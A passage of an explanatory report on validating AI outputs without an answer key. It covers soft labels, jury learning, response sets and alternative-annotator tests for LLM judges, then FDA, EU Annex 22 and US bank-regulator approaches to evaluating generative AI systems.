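A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) tests systems this way. In the second, held in 2023, teams predicted both kinds of label for four datasets, and the organisers gave priority to the soft ones. They scored the soft labels by cross-entropy, as *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) explains:

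cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of raters who chose label k, and qₖ is the probability that the system gave to it. Lower scores are better. For the comment that seven of ten raters called toxic, three systems might score as follows:

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Hard label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Correct | 0.61 |
| 0.51 | Correct | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | Correct | 1.39 |

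All three systems get the hard label right. Cross-entropy gives the last system the worst score because it assigns almost no probability to the answers of the three raters who disagreed.

The third LeWiDi, in 2025, included ratings on numerical scales and added a task in which teams had to predict how each rater would label an item (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). This task can show whether a system has learned that particular people disagree consistently, rather than only what share of people usually dissent. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict individual raters' labels from examples in the prompt. Combining these predictions gave soft labels competitive with those of other methods.

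Soft labels need many raters. If ten people rate an item and seven choose "toxic", the 95% margin of error for the 70% is about 28 percentage points. With three raters, the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Soft labels record raters' mistakes as well as real differences of opinion. If one rater in ten misreads an obvious item, the soft label is 90/10, and a judge that gives the right answer a 99% probability scores worse than one that gives it 90%.

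A distribution also does not determine what to do with the output. If 30% of doctors consider a summary unsafe, the hospital must still decide whether to send it. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls for more thought on how to evaluate systems when people frequently disagree.

The shares also depend on who did the rating. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon, Michelle Lam and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the user choose whose ratings count. A model first learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. The user then specifies a jury, for example twelve people, six of them from a group that the comments often target. The software fills the seats with raters who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines them.

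The composition of a jury can change the decision. Suppose 70% of one group and 20% of everyone else would call a comment toxic. If the group makes up a fifth of the raters, about 30% of all raters will call it toxic, and the comment stays online. If the group instead fills eight of the twelve seats on a jury, the expected share rises to 53%, enough to remove the comment. In Gordon and colleagues' field study, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications.

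Jury learning requires someone to choose the jury openly, whereas a majority vote leaves the choice to whoever recruited the raters. It does not determine who should be on the jury, and its predictions may be poor for groups with few raters in the data. It is also better suited to differences in values than to differences in skill, because the answer to a factual question, such as whether a drug combination is dangerous, does not depend on who sits on the jury.

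### Recording every rating a person finds reasonable

Majority votes and soft labels usually come from forced choices, in which each rater has to pick one option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper that proposed response sets, show what this can conceal. They describe forced choices by the equation

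O = Fθ

Here θ lists the share of raters with each possible response set, and O lists the share who pick each option when forced to choose. The matrix F connects the two, and each of its columns gives the probabilities that a rater with a particular response set will pick each option.

Take two comments, A and B, that raters must label "toxic" or "not toxic". For comment A, half the raters accept only "toxic" and the other half accept only "not toxic". For comment B, all the raters find both labels reasonable and choose at random. With the response sets in the order "toxic" only, "not toxic" only, and both, the share choosing "toxic" is

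- Comment A: (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5
- Comment B: (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "toxic" when forced | 50% | 50% |
| Choose "not toxic" when forced | 50% | 50% |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 50% | 100% |
| Find "not toxic" reasonable | 50% | 100% |
| Filter that removes a comment if at least 75% find "toxic" reasonable | Keeps it | Removes it |

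The two comments have identical soft labels, although one divides people into opposing camps and the other leaves everyone undecided. Collecting more forced choices would not distinguish them, because infinitely many values of θ give the same O.

The same problem can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. The next table adapts an example from the paper in which each judge model answers many times about one comment.

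| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Choice if both seem reasonable | Share of forced choices for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Not toxic" | 40% |
| Judge 1 | 0% | 60% | 40% | "Toxic" | 40% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Toxic" | 50% |

Judge 1 matches the human forced choices perfectly, but only because two differences cancel out. Judge 2's ratings of which options are reasonable match the human raters' exactly, and it differs only in how it breaks ties. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the share of people who find each option reasonable with the share of the judge's answers that rate it reasonable, then adding up the squared differences. People find "toxic" reasonable 50% of the time and "not toxic" 60% of the time. For Judge 1 the figures are 40% and 100%, which gives an error of 0.1² + 0.4²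 = 0.17, compared with 0 for Judge 2.

To find out how often this matters, the researchers tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They picked the best judge by each measure of agreement, then checked how well it matched people's filtering decisions and estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by agreement on response sets. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a less biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

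The human response sets in these experiments were simulated. The models gave real ones, because the researchers prompted them ten times per item for a single answer and ten times for every answer that could reasonably apply. But the human ratings came from existing datasets that contained only forced choices. To fill the gap, the researchers used a number β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have found the positive one reasonable. If "toxic" is the positive option, then

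share who find "toxic" reasonable = share who chose it + β × share who did not

The researchers tried a range of β values based on those they had measured in the models. At low values, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets, and the gap became substantial only when β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The loss could be as large as 31%, but its usual size is unknown because nobody knows where real raters fall in this range.

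They also used the same β for every item in a task. Comments A and B cannot both occur under this assumption, since A requires a β of 0 and B a β of 1. With only two options, a shared β just moves the threshold. If β is 0.3, for example, at least 75% of people find "toxic" reasonable whenever at least 64% choose it. The experiments therefore leave out the kind of difference between items that makes the example striking. Response sets collected from real people could strengthen or weaken the case for the method.

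Collecting response sets need not take much work. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate the link between forced choices and response sets, and judges chosen with this estimate were almost as good as those chosen with complete information. Guerdan and colleagues expect response sets to take more effort when there are many options, but possibly less for yes-or-no questions, because raters no longer have to settle close calls. Their first recommendation is to make the instructions complete wherever possible, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. In their simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful as three on a vague one.

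Response sets are useful when criteria are vague or raters are unsure where to draw a line. They are less useful when raters lack skill or information. A doctor who has never heard of a drug interaction may find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable ratings for a summary, even if it is unsafe.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A judge model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although evaluators often treat the agreement between people as the highest possible score. Suppose human raters are each correct on 80% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors. Two of them will agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²), but a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 80% and disagree only on the 20% that the rater got wrong.

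The ceiling depends on the task, so no fixed score can count as good. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with a person who does the same job. Their test needs at least three human raters:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's rating matches those of the remaining raters, and how well the left-out rater's does.
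3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the left-out rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The model beats this rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

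The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.2 for experts. Suppose a left-out expert matches the other experts better than the model does on 20 of 100 items, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 68. The model does at least as well as the expert on a 0.80 share of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model beats the expert, which it wouldn't do without the allowance.

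A pass therefore means that the model is an acceptable substitute for an expert given its lower cost, not that it is better than one. The suggested allowance is largest for experts, because their time is the most expensive, but experts often grade the work on which mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept that ε should also depend on the consequences of mistakes, and a hospital would have good reason to choose a much smaller value. The choice strongly affects the result, since the models they examined failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3.

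The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. The results show why a raw score is hard to interpret. GPT-4o matched the majority of crowd workers only 38% of the time when sorting word associations into 16 types, but it passed because two workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. When comparing chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, it matched the majority of experts 68% of the time but failed.

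Performance also varied between features within a dataset. In images of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on shape features, such as an irregular border. An evaluator who pooled the results across features could approve a model for a task it does badly.

A model can also pass without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. Experts who rated the factual consistency of summaries gave the top mark 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly top marks and passed the test for this quality, although its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12 across the dataset's four qualities. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer marks in such cases. This matters for safety checks, which are usually meant to find the few outputs that deserve low marks.

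### Newer models and mixed panels

A successor to the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and drops the requirement that the same people rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item and replaces one with the model's. It then compares agreement within the mixed panel to agreement among the three people, using a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement in the mixed panel may fall to 0.56, with some room for statistical uncertainty.

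The team tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every text model, including one with only 3 billion parameters, passed when identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed when judging persuasiveness. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel for persuasiveness reduced agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model that passed on someone else's task will pass on its own. It needs its own ratings, and Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough.

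In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one. Higher agreement is useful for recovering a shared view, but it can be a problem if the aim is to preserve differences, because a judge that always sides with the majority makes a panel look more united than people are. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for tasks with fixed options, the ideal judge on their test, too, always predicts the majority vote. For evaluators who care about the differences, Omar and colleagues offer a version of their test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much.

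Another version runs the test separately for each group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, passed in all 13 groups, which were defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters.

Both tests become less meaningful when the human ratings are poor. Someone who wants a model to pass can compare it with careless raters, and Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish how much the human raters agreed so that readers can detect this. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

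### When the experts share a mistake

High agreement brings a different risk, because a model that passes by resembling a typical expert may have learned the experts' mistakes along with their skill. The test can even pass the worse model and fail the better one. Suppose that three of the doctors with the outdated dosage table pass all 100 summaries, including 20 that repeat an outdated dose. One model uses the same table and agrees with the doctors every time, so it passes the alternative annotator test. A second model uses the current table and correctly rejects the 20 summaries. It ties with each left-out doctor on 80 items and loses on 20, so its share is 0.80 against the doctor's 1.00. Even with the most generous allowance, 0.2, it does not beat any of the doctors.

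Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people. Their best evidence for the test comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with known correct labels. The average human rater was correct about 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test used only the human ratings, so here agreement with people was a very good guide to accuracy. In simulations where the people and the model shared a bias, the test still accepted fewer than 5% of the models that were less accurate than the people.

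There is also a practical defence, which is that a hospital that already relies on these doctors is no worse off with a model that grades as they do. The doctors' mistakes are a reason to improve the reference ratings, whether a doctor or a model does the grading.

The photographs are an easy case, though, because people rarely get them wrong, and their errors are probably mostly slips on blurred images, which other raters can outvote. If doctors share a mistaken belief about a dose, a majority vote won't correct it. The practical defence also assumes that the model will do only what the doctors did before. In a ward, a newly trained doctor may notice that the table is out of date and tell the others. If the hospital has replaced most of its graders with copies of one model, fewer people are there to notice the mistake, and it affects every summary.

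An evaluator can reduce this risk by including some items whose answers come from a better source than the panel. For example, a pharmacist could check the doses in 50 summaries against current guidance. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for this situation, which compares how well the model and the less expert raters match one trusted expert. The second model would match the pharmacist more often than the doctors do, so it would pass.

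## How do regulators validate systems with open-ended outputs?

The pharmacist's check works because current dosing guidance is a better source than the doctors' memories. Medical regulators often have to evaluate a device without a better source. They compare the device's output with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth. For a suspicious lump, this is usually a laboratory examination of the tissue. But if one radiologist reads a faint shadow on a chest X-ray as pneumonia and another reads it as a scar, there may be no further test to settle the disagreement.

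When there is no fixed reference answer, device makers usually rely on an expert panel. For example, three specialists read each image independently, and the reference is their majority verdict or the verdict they agree on after discussion. They should not see the device's output beforehand, because it could sway them, and the study would then partly compare the device with itself.

If the device is meant to help doctors read images, its maker can run a multi-reader study. Several doctors read the same images with and without the device, often weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. The researchers then calculate how much the device improved the readings on average. Both the doctors and the images are samples, so the uncertainty in this average has three parts:

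variance ≈ σ²(reader) / R + σ²(case) / C + σ²(noise) / (R × C)

Here R is the number of doctors, C is the number of images, and the σ terms describe how much the benefit varies between doctors, between images and by chance. Suppose the benefit varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With five doctors, this variation alone gives a standard error of 4/√5 ≈ 1.8 points, however many images they read. With sixteen doctors, it falls to 1 point. A study with thousands of images but only three doctors is therefore weak evidence about other doctors. Such a study still needs a reference standard to determine which readings were right.

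### Percent agreement

When a device maker has no reference standard, it can compare the device with another test or with a doctor's reading. In its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advised makers not to call the results of such a comparison sensitivity and specificity. They should instead report two kinds of agreement:

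- Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparator's positive cases that the device also calls positive.
- Negative percent agreement is the share of the comparator's negative cases that the device also calls negative.

The calculation is the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but the names are different because a match with the comparator need not be a correct diagnosis. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are ill. The comparator misses 6 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 60 healthy patients, so it is 90% accurate. One new device makes the same ten errors, and another makes none.

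| | Device with the same errors | Device with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Positive percent agreement | 100% | 89% |
| Negative percent agreement | 100% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 100% |
| Specificity | 93% | 100% |

The worse device has a perfect agreement score, which ranks it above the device that makes no errors. Filling in the last two rows requires knowing which patients were ill.

The 2007 guidance warns against discrepant resolution, the practice of using a better method to re-examine only the cases on which the device and the comparator disagree. Each re-examined case either remains a disagreement or is counted in the device's favor, so the device's score can rise but not fall. The ten shared errors in the example would never be re-examined, because the device and the comparator agree on those cases. An evaluator who can use the better method on only some cases should also apply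 it to a random sample of those on which the two agree.

### The FDA's discussion paper

Percent agreement works well for devices that give one of a few answers, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding" for a brain scan. The maker can collect several hundred scans, count the errors, and expect the same version of the software to perform similarly next year. A chatbot that advises patients, however, can receive any question, reply in any words, and change when another company updates the language model behind it.

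The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting in November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, it met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. On 18 August 2026, the agency's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments by 19 October on how to evaluate such products. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA states that the paper proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches described.

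RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the paper draws on two studies that describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules. Those studies propose regulation modelled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The FDA is considering a version of this for devices. In medical training, examiners test a sample of what a doctor should know rather than every case the doctor might see, and senior colleagues then supervise the doctor's work with patients.

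Exams work for doctors partly because a person who can answer a hard question can usually answer an easier version of it, but language models are less predictable. In the medication-safety test described earlier, the best of 28 models answered both versions of a question correctly in fewer than half of the pairs. A device may therefore have to answer many more questions than a medical student to show the same competence.

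### Two axes of risk

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes the proposal in detail. The amount of evidence would depend on where a device's function falls on two axes:

- **Activity.** The lowest level is information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Above it come information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action.
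- **Consequences.** This axis runs from limited to severe and describes what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output.

A device that suggests hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while one that advises a patient with chest pain on whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though it only provides information. A device that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

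Makers could not lower a device's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. A device for patients may rank higher than the same device for clinicians, because patients cannot check its output. The FDA would also consider how conversations are likely to develop, since one that begins with general information can end with an instruction to act.

### Ten elements of competence

Testing would begin with benchmarking, which means running many test cases, without patients, on the finished device rather than on the underlying language model. The paper lists ten elements, and the maker would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

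| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Does the device send patients to urgent care soon enough, without sending everyone? |
| Staying within its scope | Can manipulation, hidden instructions or a long conversation draw it off its task? Does it refuse proper requests? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Is it falsely confident where the evidence is contested or out of date? |
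| Clinical knowledge | Does it know current guidelines, drug interactions and the needs of special groups of patients? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions, or settle on a diagnosis too soon? |
| Calculation | Does it adjust doses for weight and kidney function, convert units and notice impossible values? |
| Communication | Is it clear and considerate, and does it avoid pressuring patients or encouraging blind trust? |
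| Consistency | Do its answers hold up when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input? |
| Performance across groups | Does it work equally well for people with different backgrounds, accents and levels of literacy? |
| Acting through other software | Does it notice when a tool fails, and ask a person before taking an irreversible step? |

These elements need different test oracles. To test calculation, a tester can work out a kidney-adjusted dose and compare it with the device's answer. Consistency calls for metamorphic tests, which check whether the outputs for related inputs have the expected relation. Communication has no formula or relation to check, so graders would have to apply a rubric. A device's results on calculation could therefore be far more trustworthy than its results on communication, even if both appeared as percentages in the same table.

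According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the maker would specify the methods, rubrics, adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. Setting these in advance matters more for open-ended outputs than for fixed ones, because there are more ways to adjust the grading afterwards. In the wasp-sting example, a maker whose device had told patients to drive to hospital could raise the device's score from 0.35 to 0.65 by reducing the penalty for that advice from 8 points to 2.

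The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across products. Reviewers cannot do this when every company writes its own test. The paper names three problems with public benchmarks: the questions may have been in the underlying model's training data, scores may bunch near the maximum, and the questions may not represent real patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which independent organisations could maintain the test data and carry out parts of the assessment. They could keep the questions secret, but would have to replace them as devices improved.

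### Clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not carry over to the clinic, so the FDA describes five further kinds of evidence. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the device processes inputs from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, it runs alongside normal care, but clinicians do not see its outputs.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
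4. Clinicians adjudicate the device's outputs on real cases, with or without knowing where the outputs came from.
5. In a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, the device takes part in care.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

Each form solves a different part of the problem. Past records often show what happened to the patient, but they contain answers only to the questions a doctor asked, so a chatbot that asks something else gets no answer. An actor can answer new questions, and the researchers know the correct diagnosis because they wrote the patient's illness into the script. However, an actor with a clear script may be easier to interview than a frightened patient who leaves out important details. Shadow deployment uses real, current cases, but it cannot show what a doctor would have done after reading the output.

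A randomised trial can test the device without defining a good output, by measuring whether patients whose doctors used it recover faster or return to hospital less often. Such trials are slow, and serious harm from a single sentence of advice is rare, so a trial may be too small to detect it.

### Good enough compared with whom?

The paper suggests comparing the device with clinicians when outputs have no single correct answer. Digital Health Insights quotes two options: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

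Whether a device passes could depend on whether it is compared with the median clinician or with the clinicians' consensus. Suppose seven clinicians each advise on the same 200 cases, and their rates of unsafe advice are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 12%. A device with a rate of 5% would match the median clinician. But the consensus might be unsafe in only 1% of cases, because a majority would rarely make the same mistake, and the device would fall well short of that standard.

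Comparing a device's error rate with the median clinician's also doesn't account for how serious the errors are. One device might have a 5% error rate because it gives slightly late follow-up dates, and another because it misses heart attacks.

The comparison still requires an adjudicator to decide which pieces of advice were unsafe, because the median only sets how much unsafe advice to tolerate.

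The FDA asks how large these studies should be. The number of cases needed can rise quickly as the allowed difference between the device and clinicians shrinks. Suppose both give unsafe advice in 5% of cases, and the maker wants to show that the device's rate is at most 2 points higher. With the conventional 95% confidence interval and an 80% chance of success, the study needs about 1,900 cases in each of two separate groups. Reducing the margin to 1 point raises this to about 7,400 per group. Having the device and the clinicians answer the same cases can lower the number, but experts must still judge every answer.

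### Independent adjudicators, including models

That workload makes using models as judges attractive. According to Innolitics, the paper calls for adjudicators to be independent of both the company seeking approval and the company that developed the underlying model. This would also apply, in the paper's words, "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). HealthBench usually uses an OpenAI model to grade OpenAI's products, which would not meet this standard.

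Innolitics takes this sentence to mean that the FDA would accept an independent and qualified judge model. It also sensibly recommends validating the judge on a subsample graded by people, but the sentence it quotes concerns only independence. Innolitics has argued for judge models since 2024 and sells the service of building them, so its reading may be optimistic.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors, as the panels of leading judge models illustrate. A device built on one company's model and graded by another's could meet the FDA's expectation even if both models made the same mistake about a drug.

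### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential idea may be that the FDA could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored it closely after launch. The maker might periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift (gradual changes in the inputs or outputs). The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring.

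Innolitics strongly supports relying less on studies before approval and more on monitoring afterward, and one of its staff proposed a version of this at the 2024 committee meeting. It argues that a study before approval examines one version of the model on one group of patients, often months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the model and the patients change, and can reveal failures nobody thought to test for.

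The argument for monitoring after launch is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. A study of 300 conversations has an 86% chance of including no such case. After launch, a device that holds 10,000 conversations a day will produce about five such cases a day, which monitoring could find.

Reviewers still have to find the dangerous advice after launch. If clinicians read a random 200 conversations a week and recognise every dangerous one, they will find the first after about ten weeks on average. By then, the device will have given dangerous advice about 350 times. Reviewers can do better by concentrating on risky conversations, such as those that mention chest pain, or by checking which users later went to hospital. Even so, relying on checks after launch moves some of the risk from companies to patients. It also gains little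 where reviewers cannot recognise a bad answer, since they would miss it both before and after launch.

Monitoring also has to cover changes by the model's developer. Innolitics had proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced updates, and the FDA now asks how device makers should handle them. The paper also suggests a voluntary confidential file in which a developer could describe its model's architecture, training data, known medical failures and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

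The FDA has little experience with such products. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, in which a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision, determines the medical content. But MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be true, since a cleared product may not yet be on sale. UpDoc's design makes testing much easier because testers can check the protocol's decisions against a finite set of rules, and only the conversation remains open-ended.

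### Medicines factories

European regulators have proposed a stricter approach for factories that make medicines. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which these factories must follow. In critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only machine-learning models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It explicitly states that manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models in these applications. Manufacturers may use them in other applications if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

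The draft's testing rules help explain the restriction. For example, before a test of a camera system that looks for cracks in glass vials, an expert in the process defines the measures, such as the share of cracked vials caught, and the scores the system must reach. These scores must be at least as high as those of the process it replaces, so if human inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, the system must catch at least 92%. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how well its inspectors perform, which it may never have done.

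The test images must represent everything the system will encounter in use, including rare kinds of crack, and there must be enough of them to give statistically sound results. The manufacturer must also make sure that the labels are correct, for instance through laboratory tests or independent checks by several experts. The draft discourages using test data or labels produced by a generative model. Developers must not train the model on the test images, and the manufacturer must control access to the images so that developers cannot tune the model to the test.

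A laboratory can check whether a crack is present. If a language model writes the report on why a batch became too warm during production, several versions could be acceptable, and experts might disagree about which causes to mention. Because no laboratory test can label the text "correct", the manufacturer would have to turn the report into a list of checkable claims before it could follow the draft's rules on labels and scores.

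The ban on varying outputs is a weaker reason for excluding language models, since a manufacturer could nearly meet it by setting the temperature to zero. The draft also excludes language models by name, so they are barred whatever their settings.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the supervision of medicines in the EU, reopened the question of generative models at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Regulators could relax the draft's restriction without abandoning its logic by allowing a language model in a critical application only for outputs that the manufacturer can verify. For example, a model might extract temperatures from production records, and software could compare them with the original readings.

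### Banks

American bank supervisors have required banks to validate their models since long before generative AI. These models typically estimate something like the probability that a borrower will default, which the bank can check later against what happened. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% probability of default within a year, about 30 should default. If 60 do, the model is probably wrong. Bankers call this comparison backtesting. It can't fully validate a reply to an angry customer or a memo on a company's prospects, because later events never provide a complete set of right answers for them.

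On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The new guidance, known as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and, at the Federal Reserve, as SR 26-2, narrows the definition of a model. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves, because the OCC says these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use them.

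An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticised the agencies for leaving banks to work out the risks themselves. The criticism seems fair, because a bank could keep using language models after April but could no longer point to model risk guidance that covered them. In the agencies' defence, a rule written for loan models might have led banks to fill validation reports with statistics that had little to do with the quality of a memo.

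On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks, and announced it in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence*. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and rapidly advancing abilities. A system does not have to be more intelligent than people to count. The footnotes also disclose that the OCC prepared the framework with the help of such a system and that a person reviewed and approved it.

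The main principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A system's technical sophistication matters less than what it can do. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The FDA uses two axes to express much the same idea.

The framework has sixteen components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them, and several bear on validation:

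- **Purpose.** Before deployment and after any major change, a bank may record what the system is for, what it must not do, which data it may use and when a person has to step in.
- **Model risk.** Some of the established principles may still be useful, but a bank can adapt how often and how independently it validates a system. Relevant factors include how fast the system changes, whether its outputs vary, and whether another company keeps updating it.
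- **Testing.** How wide-ranging, rigorous, frequent and independent the tests should be may depend on how much the use matters.
- **Monitoring.** A bank may track rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
- **Human control.** A person may approve each output before the bank uses it, or may watch the system with the practical ability to intervene.

The written purpose is probably the most useful of these for open-ended work, because it gives an examiner something definite to check. Suppose a bank records that its complaints agent may refund up to $50 and must pass any allegation of fraud to staff. Software can search the logs for larger refunds, and an examiner can read a sample of fraud complaints to see whether they reached staff. Neither check requires the examiner to judge whether the agent's letters are well written. But an agent could follow both rules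 and still misinform customers about their rights.

The OCC's framework for examining banks' use of super intelligence creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners can therefore adapt their reviews to each bank and to new technology. But two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same system, and the bank would have no published criterion for challenging either conclusion.

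### Exclude, limit, or assess and monitor

The April bank guidance and the draft Annex 22 both exclude generative models, but with nearly opposite effects. The draft annex would keep the models out of critical work. The bank guidance neither restricts their use nor tells banks how to validate them, so its exclusion protects people only if some other rule covers the models.

Keeping language models out of tasks where a mistake could hurt a patient means that a factory does not have to judge open-ended text in those tasks. But it may have to keep a human process that makes more mistakes than the model would. A model can also influence critical decisions despite the limit. Suppose a manager reads a language model's summary of the production log before deciding whether to release a batch. The manufacturer may class the summary as a non-critical aid because the manager makes the decision. If the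 summary omits a rise in temperature and the manager does not read the full log, the summary has in effect determined a critical decision.

Assessing competence, as the FDA proposes, would let patients benefit from devices that no regulator could test exhaustively, but the FDA would have to depend on adjudicators much more than a factory does. The FDA's median-clinician benchmark and the rule in Annex 22 both compare a new system with the process it would replace. A factory can have a laboratory determine which vials were cracked, then count the errors made by both the inspectors and the model. For a conversation with a patient, the evidence that the device is as good as a clinician may come from other clinicians, or from a model trained on their writing.

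All of these regulators also rely on someone to classify each use correctly, whether as critical, high-consequence or material. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns about categories that are too broad, citing credit ratings in the early 2000s. Investors and regulators treated all securities with the top rating, AAA, as similarly low-risk, although these included both sound company debt and complicated bundles of mortgages. A regulator could make the same mistake by treating all "drafting assistance" as low-risk. A model that drafts the summary a loan officer reads before refusing a mortgage would then receive the same light scrutiny as one that drafts invitations to staff parties.

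## How do scientific reviewers judge work that has no answer key?

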